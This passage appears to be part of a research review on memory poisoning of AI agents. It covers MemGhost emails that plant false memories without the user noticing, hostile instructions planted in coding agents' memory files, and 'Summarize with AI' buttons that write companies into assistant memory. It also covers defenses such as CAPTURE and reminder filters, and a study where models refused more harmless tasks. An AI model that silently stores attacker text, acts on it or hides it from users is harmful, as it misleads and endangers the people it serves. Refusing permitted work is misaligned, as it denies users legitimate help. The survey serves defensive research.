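An attack on a personal assistant may also fail because the user notices it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, gives the user no sign of it, and later behaves as the attacker intended. The main target was OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files and can check the user's mail on a schedule.

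They wrote 108 cases, each with an inbox containing one hostile email among harmless ones, a false memory for the email to plant, and a question the user asks in a later session. The false memories include invented facts and preferences about topics such as health and money.

The attack software, MemGhost, is a language model trained to write emails that plant false memories, by trial and error against an imitation of a typical agent. It then gets one attempt at the real target and no feedback. The attacker knows the user's email address and that an agent handles the mail, but not what the agent has stored or which model it uses.

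Zhang and colleagues trained MemGhost on 52 cases and tested it on the other 56. In foreground tests, the user asked the agent to go through the mail and saw its reply. In background tests, the agent checked the mail on its own and often had no reason to write to the user.

| Model | Stored (foreground) | Unnoticed (foreground) | Later effect (foreground) | All three (foreground) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
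| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.3% | 96.4% | 80.4% | 76.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 89.3% | 71.4% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 51.8% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% | 78.6% |

All these rates are shares of the 56 cases, so the later-effect column can't be compared with the last column of the *Hidden in Memory* table, which leaves out every attack that failed earlier.

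MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly every false memory but usually revealed the attack, because it tended to write its reasoning into the reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that this habit protected the user, and that agents whose replies include less of their reasoning may be easier to poison unnoticed. When the user's request included an instruction to report what the agent had checked and done, the full success rate with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but the user would have had a chance to delete it.

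The selection of cases inflates the results. The researchers started with 200 candidates, put each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that misled it. The 87.5% success rate for GPT-5.4 therefore covers only false memories already known to work on that model once stored. An attacker who had not tested them first would succeed less often.

The emails worked because of how MemGhost wrote them. Five handwritten attacks asked the agent to silently save the same false memory, some with a standard trick added, but they never achieved all three goals with GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. MemGhost also worked on agents unlike the one it had trained on, succeeding in about 80% of background tests with GPT-5.4 on two other personal agents, NanoClaw and Hermes.

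### Instructions already in an agent's files

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a simpler form of memory. At the start of a session, they load text files that describe the project and the user's preferences, and they can edit these files. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) created such files for a fictional software engineer and planted hostile instructions in them. They then gave the agent an ordinary task and checked whether it carried out the planted instruction. They did not study how an attacker would get an instruction into the files. The table shows the attacks' success rate over ten trials.

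| Model | Add code that exposes a private key | Install a vulnerable package | Recommend a certain credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The more capable models refused to expose the key but usually installed the package, which looked like routine setup. Ten trials give only a rough estimate. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 80% of trials here, but in 60% when the same session began a longer test. The three instructions were also in different files, so the columns do not show which kind of instruction is most dangerous.

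A model that refuses to follow an instruction may still leave it in place. Opus 4.7 never recommended the credit card, and in one reply it told the user that the rule looked like an injection and offered to delete it. But when tests repeated this attack over several sessions, the rule was still in the file at the end of nine out of ten runs, so a weaker model could later follow it.

*Bad Memory* also states in its abstract that it is difficult to get an agent to overwrite its memory files through outside content. The evidence is a footnote in which Gadgil and colleagues report that they tried such attacks during early exploration and that the attacks "do not trivially succeed". They do not say how many attacks they tried or how they wrote them.

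MemGhost's results suggest that the difficulty depends on the attacker's effort. Handwritten emails failed against the strongest models there too, but trained ones succeeded. The agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, stored the false memory in 73.2% of background cases. But that agent was set up to handle mail, and nobody appears to have tried MemGhost on the coding files that Gadgil and colleagues studied.

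Text already in a memory file doesn't always change what an agent does. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, gave coding agents memory files that described removing security checks as good practice or explicitly required it. They compared the agents' work on 36 programming tasks with and without these files. The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. One of the agents was Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, a newer model than those in *Bad Memory*. The runs without the files also show how much insecure code the agents write anyway, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the planted files.

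### Memory compared with ordinary prompt injection

The best-known evidence that injections are especially dangerous when they reach an agent's memory comes from *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines ElizaOS, a framework for agents that manage cryptocurrency, in which one memory serves all of an agent's users and platforms. In a demonstration, an attacker planted a fake record of earlier exchanges in an agent's memory by messaging it on Discord. When another user asked the agent on X to transfer funds, it sent the money to the attacker's address.

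CrAIBench is a set of cryptocurrency tasks built to measure the effect of false memories. The tests put the same hostile text either in a tool's output, as in an ordinary injection, or next to the user's request, labeled as a summary of past plans and actions. The memory version succeeded more often with all four models tested, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic. With the strongest model, ordinary injection almost never worked, but the text in memory succeeded 55.1% of the time.

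The ordinary injection was less successful than the planted memory, even though only the ordinary injection addressed the user by name. An injection's position in the context therefore seems to have mattered much more than the name. But the two versions also differed in style. The ordinary injection used the name in an introduction that announced an important message, and models may have learned to distrust such phrases, whereas the memory's introduction was neutral. The gap may therefore overstate the effect of position.

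Asking the user for confirmation did not solve the problem. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas's article for Princeton's AI Lab, explains that the agent asked for permission but still filled in the attacker's address as the default.

CrAIBench put the hostile text straight into the retrieved memory, so its success rates don't reflect whether an agent would have read, stored and retrieved that text. Later studies included at least storage and retrieval, and the advantage of attacking through memory became less clear. Yang and colleagues measured how often an instruction worked immediately and how often it worked in later tasks, when it could act only through memory. A plain instruction worked immediately in 21 to 25% of runs, depending on the memory system, and in 8 to 21% of later tasks. The later rate was lower in all five systems.

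The order reversed when they used a language model to revise the instruction so that it would work in later tasks. The revised instruction worked immediately in 4 to 26% of runs and later in 9 to 46% of tasks, and the later rate was higher in every system. An injection is thus more effective through memory than immediately if the attacker wrote it for that purpose. An instruction not written for memory works much less often from there than it does immediately.

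### What the attackers knew about their targets

The attackers in these studies needed to know very little about the user. MemGhost needs an email address. Pulipaka and colleagues used the same text pattern for every document and false memory, and guessed which subjects a user might later ask about. Tian and colleagues assume that the attacker can talk to the agent once and has full access to its underlying model, but not to its memory. They attach the false memory to a broad topic such as health, and it affects whoever asks about that topic next.

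All these attacks depend on stored text lasting beyond the conversation and on the model treating it as reliable. Neither condition requires personalization, so an agent that saved only notes about a software project would have the same weakness. Memory poisoning differs in this way from the injections in the previous section that cite a user's past conversations, because those require the attacker to read something private first.

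Better wording again made a large difference, without using any information about the user. GPT-5.4 stored 3.0% of the false memories about what it should say or believe when the attack was a simple fake customer review, and 99.4% when the attack used the pattern that Pulipaka and colleagues had optimized.

False memories can resemble the real preferences that a personalized assistant stores. All six models tested in *Hidden in Memory* stored false preferences and beliefs more readily than false instructions about actions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 64.2% and 6.5%. This is probably because the memory is meant to store preferences, so an invented one looks like normal content. The resemblance also makes the later harm hard to see, because an assistant that recommends a brand listed as a favorite in its notes appears to be doing its job.

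True information about the user can also expose a false memory. Jordan Kim's files contained a policy against favoring brands. When Claude Haiku 4.5 deleted the planted credit card rule in one trial, its stated reasons were that the rule contradicted this policy and did not match the cards Kim already used. Opus 4.7 also cited the contradiction. Gadgil and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its behavior. If these explanations are accurate, an attacker who had read Kim's files could have avoided the contradiction, so personal information would have helped the attack. None of these studies tested an attacker with that knowledge.

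### The Personalized Agent Security Bench

*From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personalized Agent Security Bench, which tests OpenClaw in realistic conditions, with private files, accumulated memories and powerful tools. The tests used three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini.

In the memory tests, the attacker got the agent to change a marked entry in its long-term memory 60 to 72% of the time, and to reveal one 54 to 63% of the time. The attacker made the changes through direct prompts, writing to the agent in the user's place, which is a much stronger position than sending an email. The tests stopped once the entry had changed, so they did not measure any later effect.

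In a separate test with 131 risky tools, such as those that send messages or move money, the attacker hid an instruction in a tool's output. The most effective version made the agent use the attacker's chosen tool 53 to 67% of the time. The researchers fixed the instruction for each tool and did not adapt it to a particular user.

The benchmark has no non-personalized control, such as the same OpenClaw agent with the same tools and attacks but no private context and an empty memory. Without one, the rates show that OpenClaw was vulnerable with these models, but not whether personalization contributed. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that personalized agents have a larger attack surface because they run continuously, hold private data and have powerful tools. That is plausible, but an agent can run continuously and have powerful tools without knowing anything about its user.

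### Added risk from memory and from personal information

An agent that saves nothing between conversations cannot act on a page it read last month. MemGhost, *Hidden in Memory*, InjecMEM and *MemoryDojo* all show attacks that arrive from outside and take effect in a later conversation, which is evidence that memory adds risk. Memory lets an attack last longer and strike repeatedly. These results don't show that an agent with memory is more likely to obey an injection when it first reads one.

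The other studies support weaker conclusions. *Bad Memory* starts with the hostile instruction already in memory, and the Personalized Agent Security Bench does not test agents without memory, so they show only that attackers can exploit agents that have memory. CrAIBench compares attacks placed at two positions in the same agent's context, rather than agents with and without memory, so it is evidence that models rely too much on stored text.

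*Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of any study to testing a personalization feature. It examines agents that read other agents' posts on social platforms. The attacker's agent posts a conversation in which its own user states a preference for a certain tool. Although the post openly identifies whose conversation it is, the reading agent's memory system tends to drop that information and record the preference as belonging to the reading agent's user. Across five memory systems and six models, the reading agent later chose the attacker's tool in 92.4% of cases on average. In a variant with a second false preference, it also passed sensitive information to the tool in 69.6% of cases.

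Bu and colleagues compared planting a preference with an attack that stores nothing and only advertises the tool, through its name and description, when the agent is choosing. An attacker could do roughly the same to a stateless agent. With the memory system Hindsight, the planted preference worked far better than advertising on DeepSeek V4 Flash (80% versus 28%) but worse on GPT-5.6 Terra (75% versus 90%). Preference memory therefore added risk for some models, while others were so easily influenced by advertising that an attacker didn't need to plant a preference.

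For leaks of sensitive information, the planted preferences succeeded 50 to 74% of the time across the six models, compared with 0 to 10% for advertising. Part of this difference may be due to the tool's description, which Bu and colleagues wrote to match the false preference.

In one experiment, poisoning was less effective when the agent's memory already held genuine information about the user. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack. In all five systems, the agent retrieved the hostile instruction less often and followed it in fewer later tasks than it did on the same tasks without that history. In Letta, one of the five systems, retrieval fell from 55.7% to 7.9% of later tasks, and the agent never followed the instruction.

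The likely reason is that the agent often retrieved harmless memories instead of the hostile one. This reduced the danger but did not remove it. With the system Memora, the agent followed the instruction in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of runs. An assistant with years of stored memories may therefore be harder to poison than a new one, at least for an attacker who cannot see those memories. An attacker who could see them might word the false memory to match the user's usual requests, so that the assistant would retrieve it more often.

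## Companies that write themselves into an assistant's memory

Like the researchers in the previous section, ordinary companies have tried to plant memories in people's assistants. They put buttons on their websites with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one requests a summary but also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, so that it will cite or recommend the company later. Microsoft's security researchers described the practice in February 2026 and named it AI Recommendation Poisoning.

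### How the buttons work

Most major assistants accept links that open a conversation with a message already filled in. The attack uses such a link in four steps:

1. A reader clicks the button under an article.
2. The link opens the reader's own assistant and submits a message that the company wrote.
3. The message asks for a summary of the article and tells the assistant to remember the company.
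4. If the assistant saves the note, it may use it weeks later, for example when the reader asks which product to buy.

In June 2025, the marketer Metehan Yesilyurt promoted this method in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, calling it "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimization. Yesilyurt suggested that online shops use the buttons shortly before Black Friday, so that assistants would already have the brand in memory when customers asked for recommendations. As evidence, the post shows visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, but this doesn't establish that saved memories caused the visits, since a summary with a link could also bring visitors. Yesilyurt also acknowledged that the method was not working for people with free ChatGPT accounts.

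A follow-up in July, *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), reports that hundreds of people had responded and teams had started testing the method. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for the same industry, objected that readers can't tell from the link that it will try to change their ChatGPT memory.

### What Microsoft found

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different messages designed to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as more than 50, but that figure appears to come from the number of messages.

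All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. In most of the published examples, the company asked the assistant to remember it as a trusted or authoritative source, sometimes for a particular subject such as cryptocurrency. In the most aggressive examples, the company tried to store whole advertisements, including product features. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that add the buttons to a website, including a software package named after Yesilyurt's method.

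These companies exploited memory, a personalization feature, but did not need or use any personal information about the reader. Without memory, a button could still bias the summary the reader had asked for, but its influence would end with that conversation.

### What Microsoft did not establish

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the buttons, how often an assistant saved the note, or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. The one saved note it showed came from a demonstration with an invented website. Microsoft also reported that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported earlier.

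The report documents no actual harm and gives only hypothetical examples. In one, a finance chief signs a contract worth millions with a cloud provider because of a button clicked weeks before. In another, a parent asks whether a game is safe for a child, and the assistant leaves out the risks. Such harm is plausible because several of the companies gave health or financial advice.

High success rates in laboratory attacks on memory do not fill this gap, because researchers refined many of those attacks and delivered them in other ways. Even when a note is saved, it may influence a model less than ordinary advertising would, as Bu and colleagues found with one model.

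The researchers could have undercounted the companies, since they would have missed any button whose link never appeared in an email. The report also doesn't give the number of links to assistants they examined, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

### Reports after February 2026

In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (March 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier compared the practice to search engine optimization and predicted that it would become "big business".

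In August, the web security company Reflectiz found the buttons on two more companies' live websites. According to Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, one company sells software for obtaining user consent, and its buttons instructed assistants, without asking the user, to mark the site as a source of expertise. The other company sells security software. Every page comparing its product with a competitor's had a button inviting readers to get an AI's opinion. The button instructed the assistant to use only the company's own page and to save the company as a trusted source.

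Reflectiz also found website plug-ins that count clicks on the buttons and match them with later visits from AI companies' web crawlers. The company sells a service that detects such buttons, so it has an interest in presenting them as dangerous. It claims the effect on an assistant lasts indefinitely, but reports no test of what assistants saved or later recommended.

Other coverage from this period concerns memory poisoning in general. Faizan's article for the security company Forcepoint, *Beyond Prompt Injection*, describes how an attacker could plant false memories that outlast a conversation, but it does not report companies doing this. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, was still introducing the subject to IT managers in November.

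Google's spam policies now cover a related practice, attempting to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, the change followed a BBC investigation into misleading web content, and Google described it as a clarification of existing rules. The policies apply to search results, not to what an assistant saves about its user.

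### Why a planted preference is hard to spot

Someone who reads an assistant's memory will probably notice an instruction to send a copy of every calendar event to an unknown address. Software can also catch it when the assistant tries to send a copy, because the user never approved that action.

A note that the user trusts a certain travel site is much harder to spot among genuine preferences. The user might have typed the same sentence, so no one can tell from the wording who wrote it. The note also triggers no separate action that software could block. It only makes the assistant somewhat more likely to cite or recommend the site, and the user doesn't see what the answer would have been without the note.

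The buttons also get around the role tags that should help a model distinguish the user's words from outside text, because the company's text arrives as a message from the user.

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's memory and delete anything they don't remember adding. This is hard when assistants save most notes without being asked, because users won't remember adding the genuine ones either. Microsoft also suggests that companies search emails and click records for links that open an assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". A match shows that someone received or clicked such a link, but not that the assistant saved anything. The search could also miss links that use different wording.

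### Microsoft's safeguards for memory

In June 2026, Microsoft described how it protects memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. The account separates protections that are already available from principles that guide future work:

| Stage | Available protections | Guiding principles |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a memory | Classifiers remove suspected injections, and a second check compares each explicit request to save something with what the user intended | Save only what reflects the user's intent, and record where it came from |
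| Storing it | The same encryption, access and retention rules as for email, and a log entry whenever a memory changes | Keep a full record of what changed, when, why and from which source |
| Using it | No specific check described | Check each memory for relevance, age and signs of tampering before using it |

The check on the user's intent addresses an attack that several security researchers had reported to Microsoft. In Microsoft's simplified version, a user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and the assistant does nothing at first. Days later, an unrelated message from the user causes it to save the attacker's text, and the attacker starts receiving updates to the user's schedule. The check could block this because nothing in that message calls for a new memory.

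The same check might not stop a recommendation button. The message behind the button explicitly asks the assistant to remember something, so saving the note matches what the user appears to want. Recording each memory's source would help more, provided the software distinguishes messages the user typed from those a link filled in.

Encryption and access rules protect memories from theft, but do not help with a false note already stored. An administrator could use the log to help with the cleanup by comparing when a memory changed with when someone clicked a suspicious link. Microsoft doesn't say how often any of its protections stop an attack.

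### CAPTURE: telling a change of mind from a planted preference

A memory system could resist poisoning by rejecting all updates, but it would become less useful as the user's life changed. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) tried to build a system that can tell genuine updates from planted ones.

They give the example of a user who likes detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, the assistant reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, or may want short answers only in certain meetings. The sentence may also be sarcastic, or an attacker may have hidden it in a document. The sentence alone cannot settle which of these is true, so CAPTURE also considers what happened before it:

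1. A small language model reads each message, document or tool output and extracts any statement of preference. It notes where the statement came from, whether it applies generally or only in one setting, and whether it sounds permanent.
2. A second model, called the gate, compares the statement with the history of the user's preferences and the time that has passed. It then chooses one of six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to a certain setting, replace it, quarantine the new statement, or ask the user.
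3. The software stores accepted preferences in three layers: lasting values, preferences tied to a setting, and short-term goals.
4. When the assistant answers, a separate safety check applies limits that nothing in memory can change.

Confidence in a stored preference is multiplied by *e*<sup>−*γt*</sup>, where *t* is the number of days since something last confirmed it. The rate *γ* is 0.01 for the layer of lasting values, 0.1 for preferences tied to a setting, and 0.5 for short-term goals. After nine days without confirmation, a lasting value keeps 91% of its weight, a preference tied to a setting 41%, and a short-term goal 1%. A learned factor adjusts these figures.

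Replacing a lasting value requires evidence that appears in two separate sessions or three times in one. A quarantined statement cannot influence answers, and the software removes it after about 14 days if nothing confirms it. Quarantine stopped 58% of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked. The gate prompts the user only when its uncertainty is very high, at most about once in twelve turns.

### Why a stricter filter loses genuine changes

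A simpler defense is to filter memories only by their origin, accepting those that come from the user's messages and rejecting those that come from documents, web pages or tool outputs.

This rule can make the assistant ignore a user's real preferences or accept someone else's opinion as the user's own. Suppose the traveler to Singapore gets a better job and writes in a shared travel plan that a quiet hotel now matters more than a cheap one. The assistant reads the plan but rejects the change because it came from a document, and keeps suggesting the cheapest rooms. Later, the traveler pastes a paragraph from a travel blog into the chat and asks about it. The paragraph says that a particular booking company is the one to trust, and the assistant accepts this as the traveler's own view.

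Hossain and colleagues proved that any rule that considers only a statement's origin and the time since something last confirmed the old preference faces a limit:

*share of planted statements accepted* + *share of genuine changes rejected* ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *δ* measures how much planted and genuine statements differ in the information available to the rule, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If an attacker could imitate genuine statements perfectly, *δ* would be 0 and the two error rates would add up to at least 100%, so the rule would be no better than tossing a coin.

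In a test with 480 matched pairs of planted and genuine statements, the researchers estimated *δ* at about 0.34, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 66%. The origin rule accepted 20.8% of the planted statements and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes, for a total of 66.4%, which is close to that minimum. A rule that used the same two facts but accepted only 10% of the planted statements would have to reject at least 56% of the genuine changes.

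In practice, most changes of preference are probably genuine, so a strict rule would discard many genuine changes for each attack it blocks. Suppose an assistant encounters 1,000 statements that contradict its memory, and 10 of them are planted. At the rates from the matched test, the origin rule would block about 8 planted statements and discard about 450 genuine changes. The stricter rule would block 9 and discard about 560, so it would lose more than 100 additional genuine changes to stop one more attack. The matched pairs were unusually difficult, and in the main test the origin rule missed only 26% of genuine changes. Even at that rate, it would discard about 260 of the 990 genuine changes in this example.

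CAPTURE does not have this limit, because it uses the whole history and can ask the user. It can still make both kinds of error.

### How CAPTURE compares with trusting memories by origin

The main test used 480 invented conversations with 96 simulated users. An attack counted as successful only if the planted preference influenced an answer. The table compares CAPTURE with the origin rule and two other methods. The last column covers statements such as jokes and typing errors, which a memory system should ignore.

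| Method | Successful attacks | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, errors and weak hints saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor the most recent statement | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Trust by origin | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Simpler trained model | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE did better than the origin rule on all three measures. Much of its advantage comes from training on labeled examples, since a simpler model with the same training came fairly close.

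The comparison with the origin rule depends heavily on how the attack arrives:

| Method | Hidden in outside content | Hidden in a summary | Pasted by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust by origin | 4.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% |
| CAPTURE | 7.0% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

The origin rule did slightly better than CAPTURE against text hidden in outside content, because it rejects nearly everything from there. The rule could not detect an attack when the user pasted the attacker's text into the conversation. The overall rates weight the three kinds of attack equally, which may not match real conditions. If attacks came only from outside content and pasted text, CAPTURE would be safer if pasted text made up more than about 8% of them.

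CAPTURE's lead disappeared when attackers adapted to it. They used its published model weights to choose the most effective of 32 wordings, which raised their success rate against CAPTURE from 11.5% to 24.7%. The same attacks succeeded 22.1% of the time against the origin rule, and the difference between the two defenses is small enough to be chance. However, the attackers could not change how their text arrived. Attackers who knew that an assistant used the origin rule would try to get users to paste the text, because the rule is weakest against pasted text.

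Hossain and colleagues also collected conversations from 40 real people over two to three weeks, then replayed them with attacks added. The attacks succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE and 15% against the origin rule, but 40 people are too few to tell whether that difference is real. CAPTURE added about 2.5 seconds to each turn, and the origin rule added half a second. All the tests used small models with 8 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the assistants most people use.

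The researchers did not test recommendation buttons. Of the cases they did test, the pasted text is the most similar, because in both a company's words arrive as the user's message. The origin rule would therefore probably accept many messages from these buttons. Software that opens an assistant from a link could prevent this by labeling the message as pre-filled and asking the user before saving anything from it.

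CAPTURE treats repetition as confirmation, which could be a weakness here. About a fifth of the attacks that still succeeded worked by repeating a small change over many turns, which looks like a gradual change of mind. The security company found by Reflectiz had put the same request on all its comparison pages, so a customer who clicked the button on several of them would supply that repetition.

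## Harmless personal details that weaken a model's refusals

Accurate, harmless notes about a user can lead a model to comply with a harmful request, as in the earlier example of the padded insurance claim. They can also make a model so cautious that it refuses harmless tasks. Researchers have found both effects, though mostly under different conditions.

### How a hobby makes a harmful request look innocent

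*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* calls the first effect intent legitimation. In its main example, an invented user named Audrey, who has often talked to an assistant about hiking, makes a harmful request involving fire. An assistant without memory refuses, but one with memory retrieves the notes about hiking, so it infers that she is asking about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

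The researchers tried Audrey's history with one memory system, A-Mem, on a standard set of harmful requests. The assistant complied with 5.8% of them, compared with 1.4% without memory. To find out whether this happens more widely, they built a benchmark called PS-Bench:

1. They took long, harmless chat histories of ten invented people and let each memory system decide what to save.
2. They gave each assistant 750 harmful requests in eight categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and financial crime.
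3. For each request, the memory system retrieved three notes. The comparison assistant had the same general instructions but no notes.
4. An automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request and gave details that could help someone do harm. In a sample of 160 answers, it agreed with human annotators 96.3% of the time.

### Results across models and memory systems

The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 25 combinations of five models and five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS, MemU and LDAgent).

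| Model | No memory | With memory (range over five systems) | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 12.4–21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 10.0–14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 8.1–13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 5.3–13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 3.7–6.5 |

The paper's abstract reports these as relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. Those figures exaggerate the differences between models, because the models started from different rates. GPT-4o mini had the smallest increase but already complied with almost a quarter of the requests without memory.

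The requests vary a lot in seriousness. In one published example, the user asks how to cheat on taxes, and in another, why the president is so stupid. In the privacy example, the user asks the assistant to confirm their own address, which real users might reasonably do. A higher success rate therefore doesn't always mean more dangerous help.

*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to test newer models, including in the personal agent OpenClaw. Without memory, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with none of the requests, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with 2.0%. With OpenClaw's memory, GPT-5.1 complied with 14.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 22.0% and Gemini 3 Pro with 11.5%.

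Their results for GPT-4o mini raise a doubt about the comparison between rates with and without memory. The rates with A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS match those in the earlier paper to a tenth of a percentage point, although the two papers name different judges. But the rate without memory is 2.5%, compared with 23.1% in the earlier paper. If the rates with and without memory come from different judges, memory would appear to add about 26 points, but the real increase might be about 5. The earlier paper did not test the three newer models, so this problem may not affect them.

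### Which memories have the most effect

PS-Bench added harmless conversations on themes such as money trouble, depression and loneliness to some users' histories. Models' compliance with harmful requests then rose mainly for requests related to the added theme, and stayed about the same or fell for unrelated ones.

The results suggest that both the amount of memory and its match to the request matter, although the researchers conclude that only the match does. Increasing the number of retrieved notes from one to ten raised GPT-4o mini's rate from 25.1% to 31.2% with LDAgent and from 26.4% to 31.9% with MemOS. Adding a profile of the user's personality to three notes raised the rate by about 6 percentage points with LDAgent and 7 with MemOS.

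The effect was also strong when the request fitted the user's life. A language model wrote 1,986 such requests, and Qwen3-235B complied with 11.4% of them without memory and 25.4% with it, averaged over three memory systems. The increase was 21 percentage points for Deborah, a user who had lost close relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, but only 6 points for Audrey. People who depend emotionally on an assistant may be at greater risk, though ten invented users are too few to show this.

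Some of the effect may come from having any harmless text next to the request. The benchmark doesn't test harmless text that isn't about the user, and some of the retrieved notes gave no plausible reason for the request. For one request about self-harm, Mem0 returned a note that the user would look at a tip and another that the user had learned lots of techniques.

The same doubt applies to the evidence from the model's internal representations. In Qwen3-8B, adding memories moved the representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. The shift is consistent with intent legitimation, but adding unrelated harmless text might also cause it.

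### A reminder and a filter

In the PS-Bench researchers' remedy, a model checks the retrieved notes, before the assistant answers, for any that could make the request seem acceptable. It then writes a short reminder not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests. The assistant can still see the notes. The table shows the results with GPT-4o mini, which complied with 23.1% of the requests when it had no memory.

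| Memory system | Harmful requests that succeeded, before | After | Score on a memory test, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 | 24.4 |

With A-Mem, the remedy was less effective and made the assistant noticeably worse at using its memory. The loss may be larger, since the paper's appendix gives the last score as 21.2.

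With MemOS and MemU, the rate fell below the level without memory, so the reminder probably makes the model more cautious in general, beyond cancelling the effect of the notes. The tests did not measure refusals of harmless requests, which the reminder could well increase. Its template lists expressions of psychological distress among the reasons to refuse, so a user who only wanted comfort might not get it.

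Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead try to keep unsuitable notes from reaching the model. Their filter, MemGate, is a small neural network that compares each candidate note with the request. When a note should not influence the answer, MemGate weakens the parts of the note's numerical representation that make it look relevant, so the note ranks lower in the search. On OpenClaw with GPT-4o mini, this reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 16.8% to 4.4% and slightly improved the score on a memory test.

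### A short biography made most agents more cautious

PS-Bench tested assistants that only talk. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested eight models as agents with tools on 176 harmful multi-step tasks and their harmless counterparts. In some runs, the user's message began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. Yildirim also repeated the harmful tasks with a jailbreak, which is text that pressures the model to ignore its safety training.

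A judge scored each run from 0 to 100% by how much of the task the agent completed. The table shows, in percentage points, how the biography changed these scores and how often the agents refused harmless tasks. Asterisks mark changes that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Model | Score on harmful tasks | Score on harmful tasks with jailbreak | Refusals of harmless tasks |
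|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | −6.8* | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −4.9 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.4 | −6.6* | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.3 | −6.5* | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.3 | −3.0* | +8.5* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.0 | −3.0* | +10.2* |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.7 | +5.2* | +0.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the exception. Under the jailbreak, its average score rose from 22.8% to 28.0% when the biography was added (95% confidence interval for the increase: 1.7 to 8.9 points). The scores include partial credit, so a score of 28.0% does not mean the model completed 28% of the tasks. The appendix describes the change as a decrease, but its figures show an increase.

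The biography did not weaken Gemini's refusals, either. Under the jailbreak, the model refused 44.9% of the harmful tasks without the biography and 59.1% with it. Its average score still rose because it got further with the tasks it did not refuse. The study does not explain why.

These results mostly point in the opposite direction from PS-Bench's. One likely reason is that a memory system searches for notes that resemble the request, and those notes are the most likely to give an innocent reason for it. The biography in Yildirim's study was the same for every task and gave no reason for any of them. The studies also used different models, tasks and scoring, so this explanation remains untested.

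### Refusals of harmless requests

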